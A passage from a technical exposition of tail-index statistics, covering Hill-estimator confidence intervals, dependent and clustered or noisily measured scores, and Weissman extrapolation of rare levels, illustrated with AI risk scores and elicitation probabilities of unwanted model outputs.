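| 10 | 0.59H to 2.09H | 0.38H to 1.62H | 0.29 to 1.04 |
| 30 | 0.72H to 1.48H | 0.64H to 1.36H | 0.36 to 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.77H to 1.35H | 0.72H to 1.28H | 0.39 to 0.67 |

The interval from 30 scores corresponds to tail exponents from 1.3 to 2.8, so we cannot tell from them whether the variance is finite. An event 100 times rarer would be about 5 times as large at one end of the interval and 30 times as large at the other.

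The gamma interval extends further above H than below it because the standard deviation of H is γ/√k, which grows with γ. If γ were 0.74, H would have a standard deviation of 0.135, and an estimate of 0.5 would be 1.8 standard deviations too low. If γ were 0.36, the standard deviation would be 0.066, and the same estimate would be 2.1 standard deviations too high. The normal interval uses H/√k as the standard deviation for every γ, so it rules out large values of γ too easily. With three values or fewer, its lower end is negative.

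### Which intervals do best at small k

The coverage of an interval is the proportion of samples in which it contains the true value. *Assessing confidence intervals for the tail index by Edgeworth expansions* (Haeusler and Segers, 2007) derives formulas for the coverage of four intervals based on H. The first is the normal, or Wald, interval. The second, the score interval, replaces H/√k with γ/√k, the standard deviation that H would have if the candidate γ were true. Its limits are H/(1 + 1.96/√k) and H/(1 − 1.96/√k).

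The third, the likelihood-ratio interval, contains every γ that makes the data not much less probable than the best-fitting value does. For the Pareto likelihood, these are the values for which

2k·[H/γ − 1 − log(H/γ)] ≤ 3.84.

The fourth interval applies the Bartlett correction, which multiplies 3.84 by 1 + 1/(6k). The next table gives the coverage their formula implies for nominal 95% intervals when bias is negligible. The gamma interval, which they did not include, has exactly 95% coverage for Pareto data.

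| Interval | Limits at k = 30 | Coverage, k = 10 | k = 30 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.64H to 1.36H | 90.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Score | 0.74H to 1.56H | 95.6% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.71H to 1.46H | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Likelihood ratio, Bartlett-corrected | 0.71H to 1.46H | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Gamma | 0.72H to 1.48H | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Haeusler and Segers checked their formula on 100,000 simulated samples of 500 values, using nominal 90% intervals. For exact Pareto data, the predicted coverage was close to the simulated coverage at every k. The likelihood-ratio interval was nearly as accurate as its corrected version, and the normal interval was the least accurate.

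For Pareto data with k = 30, the normal interval covers γ in 93% of samples. The interval lies below γ in 6.3% of samples and above it in only 0.4%, instead of 2.5% each, so when it fails, it nearly always makes extreme events look too rare. The gamma interval misses equally often on each side and is as easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the normal interval with a few dozen values.

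Lu and Peng (2002), in *Likelihood Based Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index*, studied the likelihood-ratio interval and one based on empirical likelihood, which doesn't assume that the log-ratios are exponential. Empirical likelihood weights the observed terms of the average and measures how unequal the weights must be for the weighted average to equal a candidate γ. *On the tail index of a heavy tailed distribution* reports that the two methods were comparable in Lu and Peng's simulations, and that both had more accurate coverage than the normal interval.

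Empirical likelihood estimates the spread of the terms from the data, whereas the Pareto model sets their standard deviation equal to γ. Empirical likelihood is therefore less attractive when k is small. Li and Qi (2019) note in *Adjusted Empirical Likelihood Method for the Tail Index of A Heavy-Tailed Distribution* that its coverage can be imprecise in small samples, and they propose an adjusted version.

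A normal approximation is less accurate for one-sided intervals than for two-sided ones, where the largest errors caused by the skewness of H cancel between the two ends. Cheng and Peng (2001), in *Confidence intervals for the tail index*, worked out the best k for one-sided intervals and found that the best achievable accuracy depends on the sign of the second-order term.

The expansion of Haeusler and Segers suggests why. A small downward bias in H can offset the effect of skewness, while an upward bias adds to it. For a one-sided 95% score interval at k = 30, the two effects cancel when H is biased downward by about 1.9%. This cancellation is hard to exploit because we would need to know the bias to within a percent or two. The gamma distribution already accounts for the skewness.

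### A bound against overestimating the tail exponent

Anyone mainly worried about making catastrophes look too rare needs only one end of the interval. The adjusted, or conservative, Hill estimator that Gösgens and colleagues proposed in September 2026 serves this purpose. As an estimate of the tail exponent α, it is

(1 − θ)/H,

where θ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. With θ = 0 this is the usual estimate 1/H. A larger θ gives a lower exponent and therefore a heavier tail.

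The estimate exceeds α exactly when H/γ is below 1 − θ. For Pareto data, H/γ is a gamma variable divided by k, and the probability of such a low value is at most

e^(−k·f(θ)), with f(θ) = −θ − log(1 − θ).

The function f is called the rate function because it measures how fast the risk falls as k grows. For small θ, f is about θ²/2, so halving the margin requires about four times as many values for the same bound. The function is closely related to the likelihood-ratio interval, since substituting θ = 1 − H/γ into f gives the expression in square brackets above.

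Gösgens and colleagues prove that, for every power-law tail, the negative logarithm of the risk, divided by k·f(θ), tends to 1 as k grows and k/n shrinks to zero. This limit describes a rate of decay, so the risk at k = 30 can still be far from e^(−k·f(θ)). The next table uses the exact gamma distribution to find the θ that gives a 5% risk of overestimating α, and lists the exponential bound at the same θ. The last column gives the θ we would need if we relied on the bound.

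| k | θ for an exact 5% risk | Bound at that θ | θ for a bound of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 21% | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.28 | 23% | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 24% | 0.31 |

If we keep the exact risk at 5%, the bound rises towards 26% as k grows, so a larger sample doesn't close the gap. At k = 30, a θ of 0.38 would satisfy the bound, but the exact risk would then be only 0.9%, making the estimate more cautious than intended.

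For the risk scores, θ = 0.28 lowers the estimated exponent from 2 to 1.44, or equivalently raises γ from 0.5 to 0.69, the upper end of a one-sided 95% gamma interval. With the slightly smaller H that Gösgens and colleagues use, θ needs to be about 0.31.

The paper leaves the choice of k open but notes that dividing the required decay by f(θ) gives a suitable number of values. A 5% risk corresponds to a decay of log 20, or about 3. With θ = 0.1, this gives 559 values, although a calculation with the exact gamma distribution gives only about 260. Both are far more than the 30 values in the top 1% of 3,000 scores, and the assumption of a Pareto tail is harder to defend that far down.

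### When the estimate is biased

If H overestimates γ by one standard error on average, a 95% interval based on the normal distribution covers γ only 83% of the time. Coverage falls to 48% with a bias of two standard errors and to 15% with three.

The sign of the bias also matters. At k = 30, one standard error is about 18% of γ. For the next table, we treat H as gamma-distributed, with its mean shifted by the stated percentage.

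| Bias of H | Normal interval, coverage | Gamma interval, coverage | Risk that 0.72/H exceeds α |
|---|---|---|---|
| −37% | 19% | 35% | 78% |
| −18% | 69% | 83% | 27% |
| 0 | 93% | 95% | 5% |
| +18% | 94% | 83% | 0.7% |
| +37% | 79% | 56% | 0.1% |

The normal interval looks good at a bias of +18% only because two errors cancel. H is too high, and the interval doesn't extend far enough above it. When the bias is negative, the two errors add up. The formula of Haeusler and Segers includes the same effect, and in their simulations it was most visible for the normal interval.

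The conservative estimator is more useful against random error than against negative bias. In the earlier mixture of two Pareto distributions, γ is 0.5, but H averages only 0.274 from the top 1% of scores. Dividing by 0.72 raises this to 0.38, which still makes the tail look much too thin.

A larger k can make an interval narrower and less reliable. In the Burr example with ρ = −0.25 and γ = 0.37, H averages 0.50 at k = 30, and the gamma interval contains γ in about 60% of samples. At k = 300, H averages 0.69 and the interval extends only about 11% below H, so it almost never contains γ.

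A better formula for the standard error wouldn't solve this. McElroy and Nagaraja (2016), in *Tail index estimation with a fixed tuning parameter fraction*, calculate the large-sample bias and variance of H when k is a fixed fraction of the sample size. For an exact Pareto tail, the variance reduces to the usual γ²/k. For other distributions, it depends on the spread of the log-ratios and on how steeply the quantiles rise near the threshold, and we can estimate both from the data. But the bias depends on how the slowly varying factor changes between the threshold and the far tail, which we haven't observed.

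### Why no useful guarantee covers every power law

The result of Gösgens and colleagues applies to every power-law tail, but the k and n at which it becomes accurate depend on the tail. They also show that no useful estimator can give a uniform guarantee, such as a risk of at most 5% for every power-law tail at the same sample size.

Suppose some estimator had this property for samples of 3,000. The earlier construction replaces any distribution beyond its 1-in-3-million level with a power law, whose exponent we can set to 0.01. The estimator must then return at most 0.01 in at least 95% of samples from the modified distribution. At most 0.1% of samples contain a value from the replaced part, so the estimator must also return at most 0.01 in at least 94.9% of samples from the original distribution, whatever its true tail.

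The argument doesn't depend on the number 0.01. With a millionth instead, the estimator would have to return practically zero for almost any data. It would never overestimate α by much, but its estimates would contain almost no information about α.

The same argument applies to two-sided intervals. An interval with uniform 95% coverage would have to contain each possible γ, however large, in nearly 95% of samples from any distribution. More data would not make the interval informative, because we can always move the change in the tail further out. To get a useful guarantee, we have to assume something about how far the tail beyond the data can depart from the power law within the data.

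### Intervals that adapt to an unknown ρ

Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive confidence intervals for the tail coefficient*, ask how strong this assumption has to be. They limit the size of the departure from a power law without fixing its form. In the notation used here, their condition is

|P(X > x) − C·x^(−α)| ≤ C′·x^(−α(1−ρ)),

with a known upper limit on the constant C′. This covers more distributions than the Hall class does. For example, it allows Pareto values rounded down to whole numbers, whose exceedance probability falls in steps and doesn't settle to the smooth form that the Hall class requires.

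If we knew ρ, we could build an interval whose width shrinks like n^(ρ/(1−2ρ)). For n = 3,000, ignoring constants, this rate is 0.07 when ρ = −1 and 0.26 when ρ = −0.25. An adaptive interval would have the right width in both cases without requiring us to know ρ, and would keep its coverage for every distribution that meets the condition.

Carpentier and Kim prove that no such interval exists for the whole class. Some tails with ρ = −0.25 are so close to tails with ρ = −1 that no test can reliably tell them apart. An interval that is narrow when ρ = −1 will therefore often be narrow for these tails with ρ = −0.25 too, and then it can miss the true value. Widening it enough to protect against this would make it too wide when ρ is −1.

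Adaptive intervals do exist if the ambiguous tails are excluded, so that every remaining tail with the slower rate differs enough from all tails with the faster rate. For two possible values of ρ, Carpentier and Kim show that this gap must be at least of order n^(ρ/(1−2ρ)), where ρ is the value closer to zero, and that a gap larger by a factor of log n is sufficient. The gap shrinks as n grows, so fewer tails need to be excluded in larger samples.

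The result extends to a continuous range of ρ through a series of tests that estimate ρ with an error of order 1/log n. This error shrinks very slowly, but it changes the width of the interval only by a constant factor. The width is a power of n, and changing the exponent by c/log n multiplies the width by n^(c/log n) = e^c.

Their practical algorithm covers only ρ at or below −0.5, which leaves out the most difficult cases. For n = 3,000, the smallest k it uses is 54, and for ρ = −1 it uses 208. Its intervals are log log n times as wide as the normal interval at the same k, a factor of about 2.1 here. With k = 208, the interval extends about 28% on either side of the estimate instead of 14%.

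The user also has to supply C′. A larger C′ protects against more distributions but gives wider intervals, and Carpentier and Kim say there is no simple way to choose it. They offer a rule that estimates C′ from the observed departures and works best if the largest departure occurs at moderate values.

Even a correct C′ may not help at this sample size, because the guarantee holds only for large enough n. For example, the mixture of two Pareto distributions satisfies the condition with ρ = −1 and C′ = 0.99. At k = 208, H averages 0.26, and the widened interval around this average runs from 0.19 to 0.33, entirely below the true γ of 0.5.

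Someone with only the top 50 scores can't run the algorithm, because its smallest k is 54. The gamma interval can be computed from those scores alone, but its 95% coverage depends on the tail being Pareto, which can't be confirmed from 50 scores.

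## What do duplicated, related or noisily measured scores change?

The intervals in the previous section assume that the scores are independent and measured without error, but extreme values often come in clusters. Financial markets have long volatile periods, each with several large losses, and test prompts written from one template may all score highly because the template works.

Exact duplicates are the simplest case. Suppose the 3,000 risk scores consist of 600 distinct scores, each appearing five times. With k = 50, the top values are the ten highest distinct scores, and the threshold is the eleventh. Each log-ratio appears five times in the sum, but we also divide by 50 instead of 10, so H is the same as for the 600 distinct scores with k = 10.

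The duplicates therefore add no information. If H = 0.5, the gamma interval for 50 values runs from 0.39 to 0.67, but the correct interval is the one for ten values, from 0.29 to 1.04. The narrower interval contains γ in only about 62% of samples instead of 95%.

The effective number of top values is the number of independent values that would give H the same variance. Here it is 10.

### What still holds under dependence

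The Hill estimator can be consistent for dependent data because consistency requires only that the share of top values above each multiple of the threshold converge. This happens if the sample contains more and more nearly unrelated stretches as it grows. Mixing conditions formalize this by requiring the influence of past values on future ones to fade with time.

Hsing (1991), in *On Tail Index Estimation Using Dependent Data*, showed that the Hill estimator is consistent and asymptotically normal for many kinds of dependent data. Resnick and Stărică (1998), in *Tail Index Estimation for Dependent Data*, proved consistency for several kinds of time series, including ARCH models, in which large market movements make further large movements more likely. For estimators that let the tail depend on another variable, *Conditional Extreme Value Estimation for Dependent Time Series* (2025) uses a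 stronger mixing condition to prove asymptotic normality than to prove consistency.

Dependence usually increases the variance of H. In 2000, Holger Drees derived the limiting normal distribution under mixing conditions, and Jonathan Hill (2010), in *On Tail Index Estimation for Dependent, Heterogeneous Data*, extended asymptotic normality to a wider range of processes. (He is not the Bruce Hill who invented the estimator.)

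Suppose that each value is φ times the previous one plus a new heavy-tailed shock, with φ between 0 and 1. Drees (2007), in *Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence*, gives the variance of H, for large samples of absolute values, as

(γ²/k)·(1 + φ^(1/γ))/(1 − φ^(1/γ)).

With φ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the Hill estimator's variance is 4.6 times as large as for independent data, so 30 top values give about as precise an estimate as six or seven independent ones.

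Related scores do not always increase the variance. *The tail empirical process for some long memory sequences* (2010) proves that it stays at γ²/k for some series whose values remain related over very long periods. This can happen when the extremes come from an independent part of the data. For example, suppose each risk score is a template effect multiplied by a prompt effect. If only the prompt effects have a heavy tail, the most extreme scores come from unusual prompts and rarely share a template, but if only the template effects do, the extreme scores remain clustered however high the threshold is.

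### The extremal index

The extremal index is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly extreme values cluster. It is typically the reciprocal of the mean cluster size, so an index of 0.5 means that values above a high threshold come in clusters of two on average. Drees explains how the index affects the maximum in *Extreme quantile estimation for dependent data, with applications to finance* (2003). With an index of 0.5, the largest of 3,000 dependent values behaves like the largest of 1,500 independent ones.

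The index does not determine the variance of H, because the variance also depends on how unequal the clusters are. Suppose that the top 30 risk scores come from 15 templates. One template produced ten of them, another five, another three, and the remaining twelve templates one each. The mean cluster size is 2, which suggests an effective number of 15. But if the scores within each template are duplicates, a better estimate is

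k²/(sum of the squared cluster sizes) = 900/(100 + 25 + 9 + 12) = 6.2.

The largest template contributes a third of the log-ratios, so its score has a large influence on H. In general, clustering multiplies the variance by the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen top value belongs to, which equals the mean of the squared cluster sizes divided by the mean cluster size. The same factor applies to related values that are not duplicates, if the clusters have the same size distribution at every high threshold.

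For one time-series model, the full distribution of cluster sizes is enough to determine the variance of H, because Drees's formulas for that model combine to give exactly this ratio. Drees claims otherwise, but he is right that other quantities need more detail, such as the probability that losses stay above a high level for several days in a row.

### Keeping one value per cluster

If the clusters are clearly separated, we can group the scores by template, keep one score from each group, and apply the Hill estimator to the scores we kept. The sample size n is then the number of templates. Drees describes how Laurens de Haan and John de Ronde kept only the highest value from each storm in a series of wave heights measured every three hours off the Dutch coast.

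A randomly chosen score from each template represents a typical prompt, while the highest score represents the template's worst prompt. The two choices can have the same tail index but give different probabilities of exceeding a given score. The highest score also tends to be larger for templates with more prompts, so it is best to use the same number of prompts from each.

This method discards information when clusters are large and is hard to apply when their boundaries are unclear. Neves and Xu also point out that the results can be sensitive to arbitrary choices of those boundaries.

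### Estimating the variance from blocks

We can also keep every score and correct only the standard error. If the clusters are known, each one is a block. In a time series, a block is a stretch of consecutive values long enough to be nearly independent of the other blocks. The steps are:

1. Compute H and the threshold X(k+1) from the whole sample.
2. For each block, count its values above the threshold (N) and add up their log-ratios (S).
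3. Calculate D = S − H·N, which is positive when the block's log-ratios are larger than average.
4. Add up the squares of D over all blocks, take the square root and divide by k. The result is the standard error of H.

This gives about H/√10 for the duplicated scores, which is correct. If related scores vary independently above the threshold, positive and negative differences cancel within each block, and the standard error is close to H/√k.

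The documentation of the R function *HTailIndex* (Padoan and Stupfler, 2025) shows typical settings for a time series. Its example has 2,500 values and k = 150, with about 31 blocks of 65 values, separated by gaps of 15 to make the blocks closer to independent. With only 30 top values, a few blocks may contain most of them, and the standard error becomes unreliable.

Drees's 2003 paper estimates the variance of H from the Hill plot instead of from blocks. Dependence makes the plot fluctuate more, so one can estimate k times the variance by summing the squared differences between H(i) and H(k) over i and dividing by roughly log k. At k = 30, however, about 70% of the expected sum comes from the first five points of the plot, so this estimate is also very noisy.

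With larger samples, allowing for dependence makes confidence intervals much more reliable. Drees simulated 10,000 series of 2,000 values from each of six dependent models and calculated nominal 95% intervals for the level exceeded with probability 1 in 2,000. Intervals that assumed independence missed the true level more than 13% of the time in five of the models, and typically more than 20%. Intervals that allowed for dependence, with k chosen automatically, missed it 2.5% to 10.1% of the time. These intervals used at least 80 top values.

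### Resampling whole clusters

An ordinary bootstrap draws individual scores, so it treats duplicates as independent. A cluster bootstrap draws whole templates at random, with replacement, as many as the original sample contains, and keeps all the scores from each one, even those below the threshold. We then recompute the threshold and H, repeat the procedure perhaps 1,000 times, and use the standard deviation of the resulting values of H as its standard error.

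The stationary bootstrap resamples a time series in stretches of random length. *Estimating Extremal Dependence in Univariate and Multivariate Time Series via the Extremogram* (2011) proves that this works in large samples for estimates of how often one extreme value follows another. *Bootstrapping Empirical Processes of Cluster Functionals with Application to Extremograms* (2015) compares the coverage of the stationary bootstrap's intervals with that of intervals from a multiplier block bootstrap, which gives each block a random weight instead of redrawing it. Both papers concern measures of dependence, so they support using these methods with H only indirectly.

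### Modelling the dependence

If we know how each value depends on earlier ones, we can subtract the predictable part and apply the Hill estimator to the remainder. Drees tested this on simulated series of 2,000 values by estimating the level exceeded with probability 1 in 1,000. When the model of the dependence was correct and the random shocks followed a Pareto distribution, the estimate's root mean squared error fell from 15.4 to 6.1.

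Drees then added a small nonlinear term to the series, which standard tests detected in at most about 13% of samples. With shifted Pareto shocks, the error was 15.4 for the model-based method and 2.1 for the direct method. A wrong model can therefore cause much more error than the dependence it was supposed to remove, so he generally prefers the direct method.

### Many outputs from one prompt

Suppose we generate ten outputs for each of 3,000 independent prompts and score every output. The top 1% of the 30,000 scores contains 300 values, but outputs from the same prompt may be related. Let q be the probability that an output scores in the top 1%, given that another output from the same prompt does.

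*On Tail Index Estimation based on Multivariate Data* studies independent groups of related values that share a tail index. In this example, its covariance formula implies multiplying the variance by 1 + 9q. The table gives the resulting effective number of top values.

| q | 10 outputs per prompt | Limit with unlimited outputs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 107 | 150 |
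| 0.5 | 55 | 60 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |

If q = 0.5, going from one output per prompt to ten raises the effective number from 30 to 55, but no number of outputs per prompt can raise it above 60. Adding new prompts can raise it without limit.

If all 3,000 scores come from one prompt, they may be independent draws from the model's possible responses to it. H then describes the tail of the scores for that prompt and could be very precise, but it gives no information about how scores vary between prompts.

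### Ties from coarse scales

Scores can also tie because the scale is coarse. If a grader uses whole numbers from 1 to 10 and at least 31 of the 3,000 outputs receive a 10, every log-ratio at k = 30 is zero, and so is H. The estimate then reflects the scale's upper limit.

Rounding alone can create a sawtooth pattern in the Hill plot, even on a scale with no upper limit. Suppose the risk scores are Pareto from 1 upwards with γ = 0.5, and we round them down to whole numbers. We expect about 25 scores of 11 or more, 30 of 10 or more, and 37 of 9 or more. With exactly these counts, H is typically about 0.56 at k = 25, where the threshold is 10. It falls to 0.48 at k = 29 because each additional score of 10 adds a zero to the average. At k = 30 the threshold drops to 9 and H jumps to 0.57.

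Deleting repeated values would be a mistake here, since they come from independent outputs. We can instead break the ties by adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to each rounded score, and repeat this several times to see how much H changes. This works only if the rounding steps are small compared with the scores. It cannot recover differences between outputs that all received the highest grade.

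### Probabilities estimated by counting

One possible risk score is the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a fixed query produces a specified unwanted behaviour. We can estimate it by sampling many outputs and counting how often the behaviour occurs. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000 and we sample 10,000 outputs, the expected count is 1, but the count is zero 37% of the time. The estimated probability is then zero, which has no logarithm.

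Leaving out the zeros doesn't solve the problem, because the nonzero estimates average about 1.6 times the true probability, and queries with low probabilities are the most likely to be dropped. For rare behaviours, the relative standard deviation of the estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected count, so reducing it to 10% requires an expected count of 100, or a million outputs for this query.

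### Why the largest measurements are too high

The largest of many noisy measurements tend to have positive errors. Suppose that all 3,000 queries have the same elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and we sample 10,000 outputs for each. About 57 queries will have a count of 4 or more, and about 11 of 5 or more. The 30 largest estimates are therefore at least four times the true probability, and H is about 0.09, even though the true probabilities don't vary.

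Discarding the smaller values does not protect against independent errors in the large ones, although Neves and Xu give it as the reason that methods based on block maxima are robust to measurement errors. If we divide these queries into groups of ten, the highest estimate in each group is on average 2.7 times the true probability.

When the true scores have a heavy tail, measurement errors may leave H almost unchanged but exaggerate individual scores. Suppose the true scores are Pareto with γ = 0.5, and each measurement is typically off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction (the logarithm of the error is normal with standard deviation 0.4). Far enough into the tail, the measured scores have the same tail index as the true scores, and the level they exceed with a given small probability is 17% higher. But a measured score in the top 30 is typically about 1.4 times its true value. With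 γ = 0.25 the factor is about 1.9, because a thinner tail has more scores of moderate size that a positive error can push into the top 30.

We can correct the selected scores by measuring those queries again with new outputs and ignoring the first measurements. In the example where all queries have the same probability, the average count among the selected queries would return to 1. Remeasuring does not recover dangerous queries that the first measurement missed, so it is better to remeasure a larger group, such as the top 300. Choosing the 30 largest of the new measurements then introduces a new selection effect, which gets smaller as we sample more outputs per query.

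## How far can the fitted tail be extrapolated?

The usual way to forecast a rare value is to extend the fitted power law outwards from the threshold. Ishay Weissman published this method in 1978.

Suppose that the exceedance probability is C·x^(−1/γ) above a threshold u. *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* estimates C and γ together by maximum likelihood. The estimate of γ is H, and the estimate of C is (k/n)·u^(1/H). With this C, the fitted probability of exceeding the threshold equals k/n, the share of the sample above it. Taking X(k+1) as the threshold gives the tail-probability estimator:

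P(X > x) ≈ (k/n)·(x/X(k+1))^(−1/H).

Setting this probability to ε and solving for x gives the Weissman estimator of the level that X exceeds with probability ε:

forecast = X(k+1)·d^H, with d = k/(nε).

The extrapolation factor d is how many times rarer the target is than the threshold. For example, suppose the six invented values used earlier (50, 20, 18, 12, 11 and 10) are the largest of 100, and the target is the 1-in-1,000 level. With k = 5, the threshold is 10, H is 0.634 and d is 50, so the forecast is 10 × 50^0.634, or about 119. With k = 3, the threshold is 12, H is 0.78 and d is 30, so the forecast is about 171.

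### How random errors grow with distance

For the 3,000 risk scores, k = 30 and H = 0.5. A 1-in-a-million score has d = 10,000, so the forecast is 100 times the threshold. If we replace H with the ends of the 95% gamma interval for γ, 0.36 and 0.74, the forecast ranges from 28 to 920 times the threshold. The table shows the same calculation for other targets.

| Target | d | Forecast, as a multiple of the threshold | Range |
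|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 to 5.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 5.3 to 30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 12 to 167 |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 100 | 28 to 920 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 million | 3,200 | 330 to 154,000 |

The ranges widen because H is in the exponent. For a Pareto tail, the error in the logarithm of the forecast is

(H − γ)·log d + the error in log X(k+1).

With γ = 0.5 and k = 30, both H and log X(k+1) have a standard deviation of about 0.09. At d = 10,000, log d is 9.2, so the first term has a standard deviation of 0.84, which corresponds to a factor of 2.3. The threshold's error is small by comparison. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (2021) also notes that the term containing the index estimate dominates when d is large.

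When γ is below 1, errors in an estimated probability are even larger than errors in a forecast level. For a level fixed at 100 times the threshold, the estimated probability is 1 in a million, but the interval for γ gives a range of about 3 in 100 million to 2 in 100,000. The error in the logarithm of the probability is roughly 1/γ times the error in the logarithm of the forecast level, so it is about twice as large here. In a 2024 version of their paper, Danielsson and colleagues give this as a reason to judge a fitted tail by its quantiles when the tail exponent, 1/γ, is above 1, and by its probabilities when it is below 1.

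The forecasts are also skewed. For exact Pareto data with γ = 0.5 and k = 30, H is unbiased, and the median forecast for the 1-in-a-million score is 95 times the threshold, close to the correct 100. But the average forecast is 148 times the threshold, because overestimating γ raises the forecast by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

In theory, we can extrapolate very far. According to *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019), if the bias of H is negligible, the Weissman estimator is consistent if and only if log(nε)/√k tends to zero. If k grows like √n, this condition holds even for targets whose probability ε shrinks like n⁻¹⁰⁰. At realistic sample sizes, we can't extrapolate as far. For the 1-in-a-million risk score, log(nε) is −5.8 and √k is 5.5, so the ratio is about −1, which is not close to zero.

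Suppose γ is 0.5 and we want a forecast from the top 30 scores to be within a factor of two of the truth in about 95% of samples. Then d can be at most about 40, which corresponds to a 1-in-4,000 score. To forecast the 1-in-a-million score this accurately, we would need about 260 values above the threshold, or nearly 9% of the sample, and the tail would have to be Pareto from that lower threshold up.

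### How bias affects the forecast

Outside the Pareto case, the forecast has two sources of bias. The first is the bias of H. The second is that the true tail curves on a log-log plot between the threshold and the target, while the forecast follows a straight line. Allouche, El Methni and Girard (2022), in *A refined Weissman estimator for extreme quantiles*, combine the two. In the notation used here, the bias in the logarithm of the forecast is about

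A(n/k)·[log d/(1 − ρ) − (1 − d^ρ)/(−ρ)].

The first term in the brackets comes from H and the second from the curvature. They have opposite signs, so the curvature offsets part of the bias from H. When d is very large, the first term dominates.

Because of the curvature, the true γ does not necessarily give the best forecast. In the earlier Burr example with ρ = −0.25, γ is 0.37 and H averages 0.50 at k = 30. The true 1-in-a-million score is about 52 times the threshold. Extrapolating with the average H gives 100 times the threshold, while using the true γ gives only 31 times. The true γ gives too low a forecast because it describes the limit, and the tail is still heavier than that between the 1-in-100 and 1-in-a-million levels. An exponent of 0.43 would give the correct forecast.

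In the earlier mixture of two Pareto distributions, the forecast is too low if we use the average H and too high if we use the true γ of 0.5, which gives 100 times the threshold instead of the correct 31 times. So the forecast can have a large error even if we correct the bias in H perfectly.

### Using a different k for the threshold and the index

Allouche and colleagues keep the threshold at X(k+1) but compute H from a smaller number of values, k′. They choose k′ so that the remaining bias of H cancels the effect of the curvature:

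k′ = k·[(1 − ρ)(1 − d^ρ)/(−ρ·log d)]^(−1/ρ).

The formula does not contain γ or β, so the only unknown is ρ, which is estimated from nearly the whole sample. The formula can give a very small k′. For the 1-in-a-million risk score with k = 30, k′ is 6 if ρ = −1 and only 1 if ρ = −0.25. With k = 300, k′ rises to 52 and 8, respectively.

In the Burr example with k = 300, the refinement removes most of a large bias. The true level is 52 times X(31). The ordinary forecast, using the average H of 0.69, is about 640 times X(31), and the refined forecast is about 41 times. However, an H computed from eight values is so noisy that shifting it by one standard deviation changes the refined forecast by a factor of about six. The ordinary forecast at k = 30 is more biased than the refined one, but its total error is typically smaller.

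The published simulations extrapolate much less far. Allouche and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of 500 values from each of 48 distributions and estimated the 1-in-500 and 1-in-1,000 levels. They compared eight methods, including a corrected Weissman estimator from 2007 that adjusts for both sources of bias using estimates of β and ρ. The table gives the root mean squared error for the 1-in-500 level, as a percentage of the true level, for distributions with γ = 0.5. We took square roots of the published figures, which are mean squared errors despite their label.

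| Distribution | ρ | Weissman | Refined | Corrected Weissman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burr | −2 | 31% | 27% | 27% |
| Burr | −1 | 92% | 32% | 31% |
| Burr | −0.5 | over 100% | 40% | 62% |
| Burr | −0.25 | over 100% | 65% | over 100% |
| Fréchet | −1 | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | −1 | over 100% | 34% | 23% |

At least one method had an error below 100% in 94 of the 96 combinations of distribution and target. Among these, the refined estimator was best in 30, the corrected one in 24 and the original in 8. The refined estimator did particularly well when ρ was close to zero, and was best in 15 of 19 cases with ρ = −1/8. But for the Burr distribution with γ = 0.5 and ρ = −1/8, every method had an error of at least 100%.

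The comparison probably understates how well the original estimator can perform. An automatic rule chose k by searching for a stretch where the estimates of γ varied little, and such stretches often lie at large k, where H is badly biased. In the paper's insurance example, the rule chose k = 177, nearly half of the sample, for the original estimator.

That sample contains 371 car insurance claims of at least 1.2 million euros from 1998 to 2001, and the target was the level that one claim in 371 exceeds. The original forecast was 11.8 million euros, the refined one 8.3 million and the corrected Weissman one 8.2 million. Five methods that correct only the bias of H gave about 7.1 million. Allouche and colleagues prefer the forecasts of 8.2 and 8.3 million, partly because they are closest to the largest claim, 7.9 million. But with γ = 0.28, the largest of 371 Pareto values would lie between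 0.7 and 2.8 times the true level in 95% of samples, so we can't use the largest claim to judge whether 7.1 or 8.3 million is closer to the true level.

*A Refined Extreme Quantile Estimator* (El Methni and Girard, 2024) extends the two-k method to Weibull-type tails, which can fall faster than any power law, and applies it to daily wind measurements.

### Choosing k by the fit to observed quantiles

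Danielsson and colleagues' quantile-distance rule chooses the single k for which the Weissman formula most closely reproduces the largest observed values. This rules out some bad choices of k, but a good fit to those values does not guarantee a good forecast beyond them.

In their 2024 version, Danielsson and colleagues test the rule on samples of 10,000 values in which about the top 100 follow a Pareto distribution and the rest an exponential one. A good rule should include few values from the exponential part. The rule chose a k within the Pareto part in 93% of samples when γ was 1, 92% when it was 0.5 and 88% when it was 1/3, but only 59% when it was 0.25. When they measured the distance between probabilities instead of quantiles, nearly every chosen k included values from the exponential part.

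In the 2019 simulations by Danielsson and colleagues, every method made large errors when estimating quantiles beyond the 99.5% level. For Student's t, the quantile-distance rule generally made smaller median errors in the top 1% than the double bootstrap, the Drees–Kaufmann rule or a fixed choice of the top 5% of values, but it did worse closer to the centre. The 2016 version of the paper describes the rule's quantile estimates as "relatively skewed and volatile" and reports a large average error. We would expect this from a rule that often picks a small k, because a small k makes H noisy, and a noisy H occasionally produces forecasts that are far too high.

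### How far beyond the sample

None of these simulations goes far beyond the data. Danielsson and colleagues estimate levels no rarer than 1 in 10,000 from 10,000 values, and Allouche and colleagues stop at 1 in 1,000 from 500 values. Actual forecasts can go much further. After the disaster of 1953, the Dutch government set a flood standard that, as de Haan describes, required estimating the 1-in-10,000 sea level from past observations. With a century of yearly maxima, that target would be 100 times rarer than 1 in n. For the 3,000 risk scores, a 1-in-a-million target is 333 times rarer than 1 in n, so good results in the published simulations are weak evidence that such a forecast would be accurate.

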